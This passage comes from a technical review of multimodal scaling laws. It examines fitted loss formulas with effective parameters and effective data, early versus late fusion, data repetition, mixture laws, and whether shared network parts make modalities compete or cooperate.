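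How the team averaged the perplexities could matter more. Separate 30-billion-parameter models trained on 25 billion tokens each would score about 3.8 on speech and 19 on text by the 2023 constants, which are probably perplexities. The ordinary average of those scores is 11.4, but a mixed model's perplexity is normally e raised to its average loss, which gives only 8.5 for the same two scores. The ratio would then be about 1.35 even if the modalities had no effect on each other. If the team instead measured the mixed model's perplexity on each modality and averaged the two, this problem does not arise.

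Average losses can also hide what happens to each modality during training. In one run of a model with 2.7 billion parameters, perplexity on speech stopped improving for about 15,000 steps, or 15 billion tokens, although average perplexity over the whole data set generally fell smoothly. Such pauses took up less of training in larger models. A run that ended during a pause would give a misleading loss for speech, and a formula fitted to the average loss wouldn't reveal the problem.

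### Models that see images but predict only text

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues at Apple and Sorbonne University trained 457 models from scratch on captioned images, web documents that mix text and images, and plain text. They compared two designs, early fusion and late fusion. In early fusion, a single transformer receives text tokens and image patches together from the first layer. In late fusion, a separate network processes the images first and passes its output to the main transformer.

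The two designs performed about equally well. For both, the lowest loss at each level of compute C fell in proportion to 1/C^0.049, though early fusion did slightly better in small models. Early-fusion models also trained faster and used less memory.

The researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to the early-fusion models' losses on each kind of data, and to the average loss for each design.

| Test data and design | E | α | β |
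|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, early fusion | 2.222 | 0.308 | 0.338 |
| Captioned images, early fusion | 1.569 | 0.311 | 0.339 |
| Mixed documents, early fusion | 1.966 | 0.297 | 0.338 |
| Average, early fusion | 1.904 | 0.301 | 0.335 |
| Average, late fusion | 1.891 | 0.290 | 0.338 |
| Average, early fusion with MoE | 2.158 | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The losses cover only text tokens, so the almost identical exponents for the three kinds of data are not evidence that images scale like text. The models take images as input and produce only text. Image patches enter as continuous numbers, so there is no list of image codes for a model to assign probabilities to. The patches can also draw on information from later patches, which would make predicting the next one trivial.

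These constants therefore measure how quickly a model improves at predicting text, some of which comes with pictures, and not how image prediction scales. Khandelwal and colleagues still list them as an earlier vision result beside their own results, which do include image tokens.

D is also unusual in these fits because it includes image patches, which the model never has to predict. Patches make up 54% of the tokens in the standard mixture. With a fixed mixture, counting only the text would change B but not β.

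The fit predicted the losses of an 8-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.55%, but its constants are uncertain. When the researchers refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of their runs, the standard deviation was 0.34 for E and 0.10 for α, but only 0.03 for β. They also fitted the formula separately to four training mixtures, using 76 models for each, and α ranged from 0.25 to 0.33, which is too small a range to show that the mixture changes the exponent.

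E and α clearly offset each other in the last row of the table. With the same number of active parameters, the MoE models had lower losses than the ordinary ones, yet their fitted loss floor, E, is 0.25 nats higher. If E were the entropy of the test data, it would be the same for both.

### Effective parameters and effective data

Khandelwal and colleagues keep the shape of the Chinchilla formula for each modality but replace N and D with effective values:

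L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

The effective number of parameters describes the cost of sharing a model:

N_eff = N × e^(c(1 − h))

h is the modality's share of the training tokens, and 1 − h is the share of everything else. If c is negative, other data reduces the capacity available to the modality. The table shows this effect for a modality that makes up 10% of the mixture. For text, c is −0.46, so e^(−0.46 × 0.9) = 0.66. The last column follows from the fitted α.

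| Modality | c | Effective parameters | Increase in the model term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.46 | 66% of N | 15% |
| Vision | −0.85 | 47% of N | about 50% |
| Audio | −1.87 | 19% of N | about 72% |

On this fit, a model with 10 billion parameters performs only as well on audio as a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained on audio alone, ignoring any effect on the data term. The audio figure is the least certain. When the researchers left out one model size at a time, c for audio averaged −1.47, which would make the model equivalent to an audio-only model with 27% of the parameters instead of 19%.

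In the 2023 law, the competition term has its own exponent, so it can shrink faster or slower than the single-modality terms as models grow. Here the percentage increase is the same at every model size, so the loss added by sharing a model between modalities must shrink at the same rate as the model term.

The effective amount of data combines repetition with transfer from other modalities:

D_eff = U × φ(r) × e^(sum of v × h over the other modalities)

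U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes over them, and φ(r) converts those passes into an equivalent number of passes over fresh data. Each v measures how much one modality increases (positive v) or decreases (negative v) the effective amount of data in another. For text acting on vision, v is −0.58. In a mixture of 75 billion text tokens and 25 billion vision tokens, the effective amount of vision data is therefore e^(−0.58 × 0.75), or 65%, of the actual amount, about 16 billion tokens.

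That figure combines the results for describing images, which text helps, and generating them, which text hurts. In the separate fits, v was +0.40 for describing, making 25 billion vision tokens equivalent to 34 billion, and −0.72 for generating, making them equivalent to 15 billion.

#### How often is it worth repeating data?

The function for repeated data is

φ(r) = 1 + R(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R))

The first pass counts fully and each later one counts for less. φ never exceeds 1 + R, however many passes a model makes. The fitted R was 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio, so any number of passes over the same data is worth at most 2.00 passes over fresh data for vision and 2.76 for audio. For vision, the second pass is worth 63% of a fresh one, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. For audio, the third is worth 43% and the fifth 14%. Khandelwal and colleagues advise against more than two passes for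 either modality.

This conflicts with Cuervo and Marxer's fit for speech labels, in which eight passes over the same speech were worth one pass over 7.1 times as much distinct speech. With R = 1.76, eight passes over audio are worth only one pass over 2.7 times as much distinct audio. The tokenisers differ, and Khandelwal and colleagues cite evidence that MoE models overfit repeated text more than ordinary models do. Their repetition runs also mixed 5 billion distinct vision or audio tokens with 75 to 95 billion text tokens, so they didn't test repetition in a model trained on audio alone. The limit of two passes may apply only to model designs and data mixtures like theirs.

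The runs with repeated data also show the limits of adding separate terms for model size and data. In this law, repeating data changes only the data term, so it should raise the loss by the same number of nats at every model size. In the experiments, repeated and fresh vision data gave almost the same loss in the smallest models, but the gap widened as the models grew. Studies of text found a similar interaction between model size and data.

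### Testing the law on new runs

Khandelwal and colleagues tested their law on three runs left out of the fit. One trained a larger model from scratch on 200 billion tokens, mostly text. The other two started from an 8.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 100 billion text tokens, then continued for another 50 billion tokens of mixed data. In the table, a plus sign means the predicted loss was too high.

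| Run | Text | Vision | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion parameters, from scratch | +2.5% | −0.1% | −2.1% |
| Continued on 20% text, 40% vision, 40% audio | −6.7% | +0.1% | −0.1% |
| Continued on 80% text, 10% vision, 10% audio | −1.0% | +1.7% | −0.1% |

Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured loss. Five were within 1.1%, although the number in the paper's text is six. The largest model had about 1.5 times as many parameters as any used in the fit, so the extrapolation was fairly short.

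The errors are larger as a share of the reducible loss, which is the part above the fitted floor that more scale could remove. For the model trained from scratch, the text prediction was off by 0.061 nats, or 12% of the 0.52 nats of reducible loss. The audio error for that model and the vision error in the last row were each about 13%.

The reported correlation between predicted and measured losses is 0.999, but this mostly reflects the differences between modalities. The losses cluster at about 2.6 for text, 5.2 for audio and 6.4 for vision, so predicting only the average for each modality would give a correlation of 0.997.

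The law's one large prediction error was for text loss in the run that continued mostly on vision and audio. That loss rose sharply when the mixed training began and had not settled by the end. The law can't represent this because it depends on the amounts of data, not their order. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, gives more evidence that order matters. Models that trained on language, image understanding and image generation in three separate stages did worse on visual tests than a model that trained on everything together. This held for all six orders of the stages, with the same total training and overall mixture.

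#### Which interactions are real?

The fitted law has six values of v, one for the effect of each modality on each of the other two. Vision harms text (−0.56) and harms audio more (−0.80), and both values kept their sign and rough size when Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law to random subsets of the runs. Audio slightly helps text (+0.15) and vision (+0.13) in the full fit, but these values were not stable across the refits, where they averaged 0.04 ± 0.29 and −0.01 ± 0.21.

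The researchers therefore describe audio as inert. The refits suggest that its effect is modest, but they can't show that it is exactly zero. With 25% audio in the mixture, changing v by 0.29 changes the effective amount of text by about 7%.

The effect of text on audio is also uncertain. The estimate was −0.10 in the full fit, but averaged −0.24 in the random refits and −0.41 in refits that each left out one model size.

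Removing all six transfer values barely changed the average error of the fit, while removing the sharing terms raised it by 38% and removing the repetition terms raised it by 49%. Including the transfer values reduced the worst error from 2.6% to 2.2%. But when the researchers fitted the law to the four smallest model sizes and used it to predict the largest, the version without transfer was more accurate, with a worst error of 3.7% compared with 4.1% for the version with transfer.

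Sharing and transfer are hard to tell apart. In a mixture of two modalities, both corrections depend on the other modality's share of the tokens. The fit can separate them only because the sharing correction acts on the model term and the transfer correction on the data term, and the sizes of those terms are uncertain. The total harm that text does to vision is therefore better established than how much of it comes from lost capacity and how much from less useful data.

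### Does the mixture change the loss floor?

Both of these laws predict the loss of a given mixture. A developer also wants to know which mixture is best, and whether small experiments can find it. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, compared two ways of adding the mixture to the Chinchilla formula. Their additive law is

L = E + F(h) + A/N^α + B/D^β

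where h is the list of shares and F(h) is an extra loss that depends only on them. In their joint law, A and B depend on the mixture as well.

Under the additive law, the difference in loss between two mixtures is the same at every scale, so the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. The best mixture can change under the joint law. In the fitted version, it had more text for larger models and fewer mixed documents for models trained longer.

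For multimodal models, Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models of 106 million to 932 million parameters, using about 30 mixtures of plain text, captioned images and mixed documents at each size. They then predicted the losses of models with 2.3 billion and 8 billion parameters on new mixtures. The average error was 0.62% for the additive law and 0.58% for the joint one. Models trained on mixtures chosen with each law performed about equally well, and they outperformed models trained on equal shares or on mixtures from earlier work. About ten mixtures were enough for a good fit.

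They also tried letting α and β change with the mixture, but the average error was 0.60%, so the extra flexibility didn't help. One pair of exponents was enough for every mixture. This shows that the exponents for text hold when the training mixture changes, but these models, like the earlier Apple and Sorbonne models, predict only text, so it doesn't show that text and images share exponents. The team also tested models that predict both image and text tokens, and the errors were larger, at 2.55% and 2.21%.

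The additive law has a theoretical difficulty. F(h) remains when N and D are unlimited, so the mixture changes the loss floor. Shukor and colleagues interpret the extra loss as the gap between the test data and what an unlimited model trained on the mixture would predict. But such a model should be able to distinguish captions from web pages by context and adjust its predictions. The floor should then hardly depend on the shares, as long as the mixture contains some of each kind of data, which is why Khandelwal and colleagues put all their corrections in the other two terms.

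Both approaches can still fit well, because a penalty that shrinks slowly looks much like a constant over a limited range of sizes. The additive law is a reasonable choice near the fitted range, but its assumption that the best mixture is fixed becomes riskier further from it. Both of Shukor and colleagues' laws also assume that no data repeats, so they offer no guidance on using a small collection of speech.

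### Does the network design decide whether modalities compete?

Khandelwal and colleagues found that text makes image data less useful for generating images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports the opposite. In its experiments, models trained on a fixed 50 billion vision tokens had lower image-generation loss as more text was added, from 0 to 200 billion tokens, even when they had no caption to work from. Khandelwal and colleagues' runs also allow a comparison between equal amounts of vision data with and without text, so holding the vision data fixed does not explain the disagreement.

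A likely cause is how much of the network the modalities share. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The Meta and Oxford models normally have separate feed-forward layers for text and images. To test the effect of sharing, the researchers trained versions that shared more or less of the network and compared each with models trained on one modality alone. Lower is better in both columns.

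| Parts separate for each modality | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward and attention layers | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Everything tested | about 0 | about 0 |

The modalities harmed each other when they shared the whole network, but helped each other when they shared attention and had separate feed-forward layers. Whether two modalities compete or cooperate can therefore depend on the network, so constants such as c and v don't describe the modalities alone.

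The researchers deliberately kept the second modality in this experiment simple. They measured text perplexity in models that also learned single-colour images, and image loss in models that also learned strings of repeated letters. When they paired real text with real photographs, text perplexity rose by 0.075 even with separate feed-forward layers. This is a tiny increase in loss, about 0.004 nats at the perplexities of 16 to 19 typical of the study's other runs. Each result comes from a single random seed.

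Khandelwal and colleagues' MoE models spread text and image tokens over the experts in nearly the same proportions at every model size, although they could in principle have learned to send text and images to different experts. This was perhaps because the training encouraged equal use of all experts. But in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, some experts did specialise in text or images, especially in the first and last layers. If shared experts act like shared feed-forward layers, this would explain why text harmed image generation in one study and helped it in the other.

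The studies also differ in their image data and losses. Khandelwal and colleagues' models predict image codes, whereas the Meta and Oxford models mostly remove noise. The Meta and Oxford team compared the shared and separate designs at only one model size, so their results can't show whether competition fades as models grow, which is an assumption of both the 2023 and 2026 laws.
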